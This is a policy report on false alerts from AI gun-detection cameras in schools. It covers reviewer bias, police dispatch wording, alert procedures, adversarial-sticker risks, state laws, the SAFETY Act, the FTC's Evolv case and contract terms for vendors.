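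A gun detection vendor could similarly play the clip for two seconds before drawing the box. The delay wouldn't entirely remove the suggestion that a gun is present, because reviewers know that the software has flagged every clip they see. Telling them how the software fails may also help. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports that people who knew about the system's drawbacks relied on it less and still benefited from it.

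The rarity of real guns pushes reviewers the other way, toward missing them. In an experiment that Kunar describes, people missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, 16 percent when a tenth did and 30 percent when only one in a hundred did. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. People could tell targets from other objects about as well when targets were rare, but they demanded more evidence before reporting one. The paper found no significant difference between novices and professionals. Small studies reported larger effects, so the average may be exaggerated.

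Feedback after every image made the shift stronger, presumably because it kept telling people that there had been nothing to find. Without feedback, people sorting objects into categories sometimes do the opposite and stretch the rare category to include doubtful cases. Judging a single boxed object is arguably closer to sorting than to searching. It is therefore hard to predict whether gun reviewers will become too reluctant or too willing to call an object a gun, and a vendor would have to measure this.

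Frequent false alarms also make people respond more slowly and less often, which *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls the "cry wolf phenomenon". Ignoring alerts and relying on them too much can both occur in one workplace. *Deciding with the machine* describes a nurse who dismisses sepsis alerts by reflex after weeks of false ones, and a novice who doesn't report a patient's decline because the system flagged nothing.

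### Whether sending officers is the safer error

Vendors have a reasonable case for quick review. ZeroEyes argues that real guns appear at odd angles, partly hidden and at low resolution, so a reviewer who insisted on a clear view would reject many of them. The software has already found the object, and a trained person may need only a few seconds to judge it.

The company's co-founder also defended sending police to Lawton Chiles as better than not sending them. Whether it is better depends partly on what information the officers receive on the way.

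Paul Taylor, a former police officer, tested this in *Dispatch Priming and the Police Decision to Use Deadly Force* (2019), a randomised experiment with 306 serving officers. Police1's *How ‘dispatch priming’ can drive some disastrous shooting decisions* describes the design. All the officers heard about a possible trespasser looking into the windows of a house. A third heard nothing more, a third also heard that he appeared to be holding a gun, and a third that he appeared to be talking on a phone. In a firearms simulator, each officer then met a man with his hand in his jacket pocket. For about half the officers, the man quickly pulled out a phone and pointed it at them.

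| What the officer heard on the way | Shot the man with the phone |
|---|---|
| He appears to be holding a gun | 62% |
| Nothing more | 28% |
| He appears to be talking on a phone | 6% |

The officers all met the same man, and one sentence from a dispatcher more than doubled the rate at which they shot him. The percentages are not estimates of how often police would shoot a student, because each comes from only about 50 officers and the man's movement was meant to look threatening.

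Two other studies suggest that an armed response is risky even without a misleading dispatch. In a realistic training scenario described in *A Reasonable Officer*, 25 of 122 participants shot a bystander who suddenly pointed a phone at them and said he was filming. They had just shot someone else, so the moment was unusually stressful. *Wielding a gun increases judgments of others as holding guns* examines evidence that people holding a gun are more likely to think someone else has one. Officers who arrive with guns drawn may therefore be worse at recognising a harmless object.

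Sending police can still be right when a reviewer sees what looks like a gun. But it isn't a cautious default for every doubtful image, and it is much less safe if the dispatcher describes the image as if a witness had reported a gun.

### A procedure for confirming and cancelling

One person on each shift should have the authority to confirm or cancel alerts for the district, and a named deputy should take over if that person doesn't answer within 30 seconds. If neither answers within a minute, the alert should go to the police marked unreviewed. Anyone who sees a gun or hears a shot should call 911 directly.

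Few other people need to see the image. Principals and teachers need an instruction, such as "keep students in their rooms", and a second message that lifts it. A principal who doubts a cancellation should be able to ask the person in charge to look again, but not to restart the alert alone.

A cancellation should replace the alert everywhere the alert appears. The text message should link to a live page instead of including the picture, so that the page can cover the picture with the word "cancelled". At Kenwood, a principal missed the cancellation while enlarging the picture. Since the software can't recall a police car, the person who cancels should also phone the dispatcher, who should repeat the cancellation back and radio it to the officers.

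Dispatchers need separate messages for possible and confirmed guns. For a possible gun, the dispatcher could tell officers, "Camera software flagged an object at 7:04. Reviewers can't tell what it is. Nobody at the school has reported a gun." For a confirmed gun, the dispatcher could say, "A reviewer can see what looks like a handgun on video." Even then, "confirmed" only means that a person has seen something that looks like a gun, because nobody can rule out a good replica from video.

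The word "possible" is probably not enough by itself. Taylor's dispatch was already hedged, since officers heard that the man "appears to be" holding a gun. Explaining where the report came from and what else the object might be should work better, though nobody has tested that for camera alerts. It may also slow officers' response to a real gun. Taylor noticed that officers who expected a phone shot much later when the man pulled out a gun, although all of them did shoot.

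The response can then follow the reviewer's answer:

- **Harmless object:** the reviewer cancels, and nobody at the school has to do anything.
- **Can't tell:** the school keeps students in their rooms and locks the outside doors while the district checks live video and calls the front office. If there is still no answer after 60 seconds, police go with the "possible" message.
- **Visible gun:** the district calls 911 and locks down at once, and keeps watching in case it has to correct the report.

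If someone is pointing the object at people, or a crowd is running from it, the reviewer should skip the middle step. Staff shouldn't approach the person to check what the object is.

Each of these checks takes time that the school may not have. The district's review time in the table comes from the Kenwood timeline published by Baltimore County Public Schools (2025). The other times are estimates, which a district should replace with its own.

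| Choice | Delay if the gun is real |
|---|---|
| Play the clip before showing the box | 2 seconds |
| Wait for video from after the detection | 5 seconds |
| Look at a second camera | 10 to 20 seconds |
| Require the district to confirm after the vendor | 1 to 2 minutes |
| Limit authority to one person and a deputy | None if the first person answers, up to a minute if neither does |
| Take up to 60 seconds over a "can't tell" | Up to 1 minute |
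| Replace the alert when someone cancels it | None, unless the cancellation is wrong; then nobody responds until someone sees the gun |
| Send police with the "possible" message | None in travel, but officers may be slower to react to a gun |

At Kenwood, the first officer arrived six minutes after the principal reported the alert. An extra 90 seconds of checking would make such a response 25 percent longer, a serious delay if someone is shooting. Locking the doors immediately gives students some protection while the district checks. But it also gives anyone trying to disrupt the school part of what they wanted, so the district should end the hold quickly.

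The district's confirmation adds more delay than any other check. It is worth keeping if the district's reviewers reject many false alerts that the vendor's staff pass, which the district can determine from its own log. If the reviewers almost never disagree with the vendor, their confirmation mostly adds delay.

### Checking the reviewers with known images

Airports already check their screeners with a system called Threat Image Projection, which adds a fictitious weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag and tells the screener immediately afterwards that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall too low must retrain, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026).

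Gun detection also needs the reverse test, in which reviewers see harmless images they might mistake for guns. These images should stay in the practice queue, because a mistaken confirmation could send police to a school rather than just delay a suitcase, as it would at an airport.

The practice queue should include images of guns as well as harmless images. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10 percent of the displays. The students found more of the rare Ts when the researchers added 50 trials, either all or half of which contained a T. Later experiments suggested that this worked mainly by making the target seem more common. Practicing only on harmless images could presumably make guns seem even rarer and lead reviewers to miss more of them.

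Suppose a vendor gives each reviewer 200 harmless clips and 50 clips of guns over a few months, all at the image quality of the district's cameras. A reviewer who wrongly confirms 10 of the harmless clips has a measured error rate of 5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2 to 9 percent. If the same reviewer misses three of the guns, the miss rate is 6 percent, with an interval of about 1 to 17 percent. Because that interval is so wide, the vendor should combine reviewers' results before drawing conclusions about missed guns. Guns are far more common in the test clips than in real alerts, so reviewers will probably miss a smaller share of them in the test than on the job.

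Reviewers should find out immediately when they miss a gun, as Becker and colleagues recommend. Feedback on harmless clips may be safer as a weekly summary. In the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, feedback after every image strengthened the bias towards reporting nothing. Feedback after a whole block of images had no reliable effect, but the evidence on blocks came from a single publication.

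These checks are more useful for measuring reviewers than for improving them. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted test images did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that an earlier method, bursts of known targets with feedback, helped people find more of the rare targets but also raised false alarms.

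### Noticing that someone is causing the alerts

A reviewer who handles alerts one at a time may not notice that the last four came from the same corridor. Computer security teams have the same problem with warnings of break-ins. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey covering 119 records, treats linking related alerts, or correlation, as a separate stage after filtering and triage. Gun detection software could link alerts by showing each new one beside recent alerts from the same camera or with a similar object.

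The district's baseline shows how unusual a cluster is. Suppose a school averages one alert every ten days, or 0.1 a day, which is near the top of the range that Baltimore County's figures suggest. If alerts arrive independently, the chance of three or more in one day is

1 − e^(−0.1) × (1 + 0.1 + 0.1²/2) ≈ 0.00015

or about one in 6,500. That looks suspicious for a single school. But Matthews reports that Baltimore County has the system in 165 schools, which makes 29,700 school-days in a 180-day year, so the district should expect four or five such days a year by chance. It will get more than that in reality, because a drama rehearsal can set off the same camera all afternoon.

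A cluster of alerts therefore justifies a closer look but not an accusation. Stronger signs that someone is triggering alerts on purpose are the same print on different people's bags, someone holding an object up to the camera, or repeated alerts just before exams.

Reviewers still have to look at every alert in the cluster, because a real gun could appear in the middle of a series of pranks.

### After a suspected induced alert

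The district should save the original video from every camera that covered the scene before the system overwrites it. It should also save the detector's score, the software version, the threshold and a record of who clicked what. A screenshot isn't enough, because compression and resizing can change how the detector scores the image. If there is a sticker or an object, staff should photograph it for the file and store it out of sight of the cameras.

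The vendor needs to know the same day, through a private channel, so that it can protect its other customers. It can also test whether the print caused the alert by running the saved video again with the print covered. If the gun score drops sharply, and covering an equally large area elsewhere makes no difference, the print was probably responsible. That result doesn't show intent, because the student may have chosen the sticker just because they like it.

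Staff and police should treat the person on camera as a possible victim until evidence shows otherwise. Even the owner of the print may not know that it can trigger a false alert. Someone should explain to the student and their parents what the software flagged, correct any police or school record that describes an armed person, and postpone any decision about discipline.

The harm can also outlast the search. According to The Baltimore Banner, Allen was in therapy the following month and avoided the benches where police had detained him. Government Technology reported that Kenwood's principal offered counselling to Allen and to the students who witnessed the incident. A district should do the same whether or not it suspects a prank.

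The district should not publish the image, because other people could copy the print. Parents and journalists have good reasons to ask what happened, and the district can answer them by describing the object and the response, or by releasing a frame with the print and the student's face fully covered. Light blurring may not hide a large pattern.

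## What districts can require of vendors, and what the law requires

A district that wants logs, tests or a second reviewer must negotiate for them, because the law requires very little. As of December 2026, no state or federal rule appears to require vendors to test gun detection software against deliberate deception. Several states pay for the software and set conditions on what schools may buy, but those conditions focus more on who the vendor is than on how often its software is wrong.

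### State laws and grants

An amendment to the Michigan Legislature's *The State School Aid Act of 1979* (2023) let districts share up to $3 million in 2023–24 for software that detects visible firearms on existing cameras. The seller had to be the software's developer, and the software had to be designated as "qualified anti-terrorism technology" under the federal SAFETY Act. ALEC's *Use of AI Firearm Detection Software in Schools*, a model bill from a group that drafts legislation for state lawmakers, also requires this designation.

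*Utah State Legislature Funds Gun Detection Technology and Incident Management System* (Campus Security Today, January 2024) described ZeroEyes's product as the only AI gun detection platform for video with a SAFETY Act designation, so a law that required the designation came close to naming the vendor. Fortune (2024) reported that ZeroEyes appeared to be the only firm to qualify under laws in Michigan and Utah and under bills that had passed in Florida and Iowa. ZeroEyes co-founder Sam Alaimo told Fortune that the company was not paying legislators to write it into their bills. Other vendors may have obtained the designation since, and a district can check the list on the SAFETY Act website.

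Kansas has a larger programme. The Kansas Attorney General's *Kansas Safe and Secure Firearm Detection Grant Program* describes a $10 million fund that pays up to $500,000 per school district, first come, first served. The state reserves $2.5 million for each congressional district, so five school districts taking the maximum would use it up. A school with a grant must buy from a vendor the state has chosen, and it loses the money if it misses the invoice deadline. Schools therefore have a reason to sign quickly and hardly any bargaining power, so the state is much better placed to demand test results.

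The Kansas tender, as listed on the procurement site BidNet Direct, requires a vendor-run monitoring centre with "highly trained analysts who rapidly assess threats". A bill published by the Louisiana Legislature has a similar requirement. This is the most useful condition in these state documents against a computed patch, but it requires speed and training without setting an error rate.

Some lawmakers want to make weapon detection compulsory. Georgia's House passed a bill to do so in early 2026, but it died on 2 April, according to BillTrack50's *GA HB1023* (2026). One version published by the Georgia General Assembly would have let school boards detect weapons by "electronic, analytical, visual, olfactory, or other means", presumably including dogs. *States Push AI Weapons Detection as Part of School Safety* (Blad, 2026) reported in March that similar bills in South Carolina and Rhode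 Island had not reached a full vote in either chamber.

The false alerts of 2025 don't seem to have led to a law about them. Maryland has a relevant study under way, but the state ordered it before the Kenwood incident. The law, the Maryland General Assembly's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools*, requires the state's school safety centre to request any available assessments of the technology, but does not require it to run tests.

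In its interim report, the Maryland Center for School Safety (2025) wrote that every alert needs human verification because no system is fully accurate. This advice doesn't bind districts. Four of Maryland's 24 school systems were using AI video detection and six were considering it. The centre planned to gather formal evaluations of efficacy, bias, privacy and risk management in the second year, and its final report was due on 1 December 2026. The law keeps information about individual schools out of the public record, so the final report may not tell parents how their own school's cameras perform.

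Federal money comes with a vaguer condition. Under a school safety grant statute published by govinfo, grants cover up to 75 percent of a programme's cost, and applicants are expected to use "evidence-based strategies and programs". A district applying for such a grant to buy gun detection might struggle to find the evidence, given the lack of independent studies.

### What a SAFETY Act designation shows

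Congress passed the SAFETY Act in 2002 so that fear of lawsuits wouldn't keep companies from selling anti-terrorism products. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) runs the programme. According to DHS's *FAQs*, a designated seller must carry a set amount of liability insurance, and its liability for an act of terrorism can't exceed that amount. If DHS set the figure at $10 million and victims of an attack claimed $50 million, the seller would owe at most $10 million. It would also owe no punitive damages. Certification, a higher level than designation, gives the seller a further legal defence.

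None of this protects a vendor when a harmless object causes a false alert. According to DHS, the act "does not limit liability" for harm when no act of terrorism has occurred. Even a school shooting counts as an act of terrorism only if the Secretary of Homeland Security determines that it meets the definition. Planting a sticker might well be unlawful and cause harm, but DHS says an act of terrorism must also use weapons or other methods meant to cause "mass destruction, injury, or other loss". A lawyer could argue that an induced false alert falls under "other loss", but the Secretary seems very unlikely to agree.

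David Riedman, a school shooting researcher, thinks states should not rely on the programme. In *Why AI fails with image classification and computer vision*, he calls the application "self-certification paperwork" that involves no federal testing. DHS's own pages support him on testing. DHS does not accept samples of a technology and has not adopted standards for evaluating one. It judges the material the seller submits, and a lack of studies doesn't by itself rule out approval.

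DHS does more than accept a vendor's self-certification. It keeps a pool of reviewers from government, national laboratories and universities, and it can turn applications down. A DHS handout gives the standard for designation as "proven effectiveness". The vendor has to supply evidence that its product works, which for a detector typically includes false alarm rates in a realistic environment. Experts check this evidence without checking the product itself.

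DHS does not ask for adversarial testing in its public guidance. The *SAFETY Act Fact Sheet* (2012) lists seven criteria for designation, including past use, readiness for deployment and the risk to the public without the technology. None mentions attempts to deceive the technology. A vendor could include adversarial tests in its application, but applications are confidential, so a district would learn of the tests only from the vendor.

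A designation normally lasts five years, which is a long time for software that the vendor keeps retraining. Sellers must tell DHS about significant modifications but not routine ones. It is unclear whether retraining a detector counts as a significant modification, even if its false alert rate has doubled. A district should ask which software version the vendor's application described and whether the vendor has reported any changes since. The answers won't show how the product performs on the district's cameras, and DHS warns that a designation is not an endorsement.

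### The case against Evolv

In November 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, filed a complaint against Evolv and a proposed settlement. Evolv sells weapon scanners to schools, and according to the FTC, its scanners were in more than 800 schools across 40 states.

The FTC alleged that Evolv falsely claimed its scanners detect all weapons, ignore harmless personal items, and are more accurate than metal detectors. It cited an incident in which a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that someone then used to stab a student. School officials raised the sensitivity afterwards, and the false alarm rate reached 50 percent. The FTC also disputed a claim that the scanners cut labour costs by 70 percent.

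The settlement prohibited Evolv from misrepresenting its products' accuracy, false alarm rates or test results. It also let certain school customers cancel contracts signed between April 2022 and June 2023. Evolv offered 65 districts that option and later reported that five had taken it, according to Blad. Some of the other 60 may have been happy with their scanners, but others may have had no replacement, so the low number is weak evidence that the scanners are accurate.

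Evolv admitted no wrongdoing, and a spokesperson told the BBC that the FTC "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of our technology". The commissioners all voted for the action, though Melissa Holyoak objected to one part of the order in her *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024). She described the claims at issue as "false or unsubstantiated". The word "unsubstantiated" matters to other vendors because a company can get into trouble for an accuracy claim it can't support, even if nobody has proved the claim wrong.

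The order binds only Evolv, and because the case settled, no court ruled on the allegations. But the law on deceptive claims applies to camera vendors too. A company that advertises "zero false positives", as one version of ZeroEyes's page did, would need evidence for that claim. In its coverage of the settlement, StateScoop noted that school safety experts had also criticised ZeroEyes's marketing.

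This kind of enforcement depends on what a vendor claims, which leaves a large gap. A vendor that never mentions stickers or printed pictures has no claim to substantiate. A district should therefore ask for a written statement about deliberate false alerts and attach it to the contract. It should also check any claim about outside testing with the tester. Evolv claimed that the UK government had tested and approved its technology, but the BBC found that this was false.

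### Questions to ask before signing

A district has more bargaining power before it signs a contract than afterward. Igbonoba reported annual prices of $385 per camera stream for one VOLT AI customer and $500 for Omnilert, before discounts for larger orders. At those prices, a district with 500 cameras would pay between $192,500 and $250,000 a year. For that money, it can reasonably expect answers to the questions below.

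| Question | A good answer | An evasive answer |
|---|---|---|
| How many alerts and false alerts does each camera produce? | Counts at every stage, with the number of cameras and days | "We are over 99 percent accurate" |
| What happened when you tried to make it report a gun that wasn't there? | A dated summary for the current model at the district's threshold, including attempts that worked | "Our model has learned from millions of images" |
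| May the district run its own tests? | Yes, with notice, and it may share the results with other districts | "We can arrange a demonstration" |
| What happens when you change the model? | The district gets notice and new results for both false alerts and missed guns | "The system is always improving" |
| What records do you keep? | Scores, software versions, thresholds and reviewers' decisions, which the district can export | "We store nothing, to protect privacy" |
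| Will you report incidents at other schools? | Yes, within three days, without naming the school | "We can't discuss other customers" |
| Who pays if a false alert harms someone? | The vendor pays for its own errors, including its reviewers' | "The customer makes the final decision" |

The district then has to make each good answer an obligation in the contract. The terms below, including the time limits, are proposals for the district's lawyer to adapt.

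A district can require the vendor to report every month, for each camera, how many detections its software made, how many its reviewers forwarded and how many were false. The contract should define a false alert as one raised when no weapon is present, so that the vendor can't leave out cases like the clarinet that triggered an alert.

**Adversarial tests.** The vendor supplies a summary of its tests before the district signs the contract and another each year. Each summary should report separately on printed patterns, look-alikes and plain pictures of guns. If the vendor hasn't tested one of these, saying so is better than a vague assurance, provided it agrees to a date for the test.

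**The right to test.** The contract can let the district stage tests on its own cameras and require the vendor to provide a separate copy of the software that can't alert the police. The vendor can fairly ask for two weeks' notice and insist that any pattern that triggers a false alert stays private, but it shouldn't be able to block the district from publishing how often the patterns work. A trial period that lets the district cancel and get a refund, like the one Hempfield is getting for its Wi-Fi sensors, would also help.

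A district can require the vendor to give 14 days' notice before changing the model, the threshold or the alert rule. It can also require the vendor to replay the same recorded clips before and after the change and report the difference. If the new version does worse, the contract can let the district keep the old one while the vendor fixes it. The contract can also let the vendor install an urgent security fix right away and report the test results within a week.

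**Logs.** A district can require the vendor to record the software version with every alert and keep the record for at least a year. The privacy objection has some force, because footage that directly relates to a student and that a school keeps for official purposes is an education record under federal privacy law, as the Maryland Center for School Safety notes. The vendor can delete most video early and keep the scores and decisions, which take up little space and needn't identify anybody. Once someone suspects that a false alert was induced, the vendor has to keep the original video.

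Districts can require the vendor to tell every customer within three days if a false alert anywhere brings armed police or locks down a school. If the vendor suspects that someone used a printed image to trigger an alert deliberately, it should send customers a private warning the same day, describing what reviewers should look for without including a copy of the image.

**Liability.** The Kenwood lawsuit names school officials as well as the vendor, so a district can't assume that only the vendor will be sued. A contract can't limit a student's claims, but it can set who pays for them. The vendor should cover losses caused by its software's defects and its reviewers' mistakes, and the district should cover those caused by its own staff, such as a principal who acts on a cancelled alert. A SAFETY Act designation doesn't replace these terms, because DHS distinguishes the Act's cap on liability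 from indemnification, which means paying for claims against someone else.

A separate clause in the contract should set a minimum number of human reviewers on duty and forbid automatic escalation unless the district agrees in writing. Stanley predicted in 2022 that if gun detection caught on, vendors would be likely to drop their human reviewers, who are expensive. In Maryland, some vendors already sell human verification as an optional extra.

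Fining the vendor for every false alert would give it a reason to raise the threshold until the software missed more guns. Any penalty should depend on both the false alert rate and the share of guns the software finds in a fixed set of test clips. If the vendor misses the agreed level on either one for three months, the district should be able to cancel without a fee.

### Vendors' reasons for secrecy

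Vendors have good reasons not to publish everything. A working pattern could spread to other schools, and even a list of weak angles or distances could help someone hide a real gun. Competitors could use details of the training data. Customers have a right to keep their incidents and camera positions private.

These reasons justify withholding the pattern but not the success rate. If a vendor discloses that a printed pattern triggered an alert in 3 of 200 passes, the district learns a good deal about its risk, and a student gets very little help in causing a false alert. A vendor that has never run the test can also hide that fact by refusing to disclose anything.

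A sensible compromise is for the vendor to give an independent tester confidential access to its system. The district, or preferably a group of districts, chooses the tester and pays for the work, so that the vendor can't shape the result as Evolv did with NCS4. The tester signs a confidentiality agreement and gets the software, the vendor's earlier results and permission to attack the system. If the tester finds a serious weakness, the vendor has 90 days to fix it before the districts publish a summary. The vendor may correct factual errors and ask the tester to remove details that would help an attacker, but it can't remove the number of attempts, the number that succeeded or the settings used.

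Small districts can't easily pay for this testing alone, but a state that already funds the software could pay for it once on behalf of all its districts. In Kansas, one percent of the programme's funding would be $100,000, and the state could make future grants conditional on the result. The price of a proper test depends on how many products and attacks it covers, and there is no public example to base an estimate on. Kenneth Trump, a school safety consultant who calls the market largely unregulated, and Elisa Mula, a surveillance expert, both recommended third-party safety assessments to Igbonoba, though neither was discussing adversarial patches.

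### Whether hoax laws cover a planted trigger

Laws against false reports generally punish people who knowingly give the authorities false information about an emergency. These laws clearly cover a person who phones in an invented gunman. Someone who puts a sticker on a bag hasn't spoken to anybody, so a defence lawyer could argue that the software made the report. A prosecutor would answer that the person used the software to send a false message, much as someone might pull a fire alarm. The outcome would depend partly on the wording of the state's law, and there is no public case of an adversarial sticker to show how a court would decide.

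States have also been raising penalties for school threats, as Georgia did in 2025, according to Sightseers Delight's *Georgia governor signs school safety, Riley Gaines Act*. But a threat usually has to communicate an intention to harm. A coloured pattern on a rucksack doesn't obviously do that, though holding a replica gun up to a camera comes much closer.

Intent would usually be the hardest part to prove. A student may wear a T-shirt with a gun on it because they like the band, or pose with a clarinet without expecting an alert. Someone might also wear an adversarial pattern to protest surveillance, hoping to confuse the cameras but not to bring police. Messages about a plan to trigger an alert would be better evidence of intent. So would a print hidden on another student's bag, though investigators may have no footage of whoever attached it.
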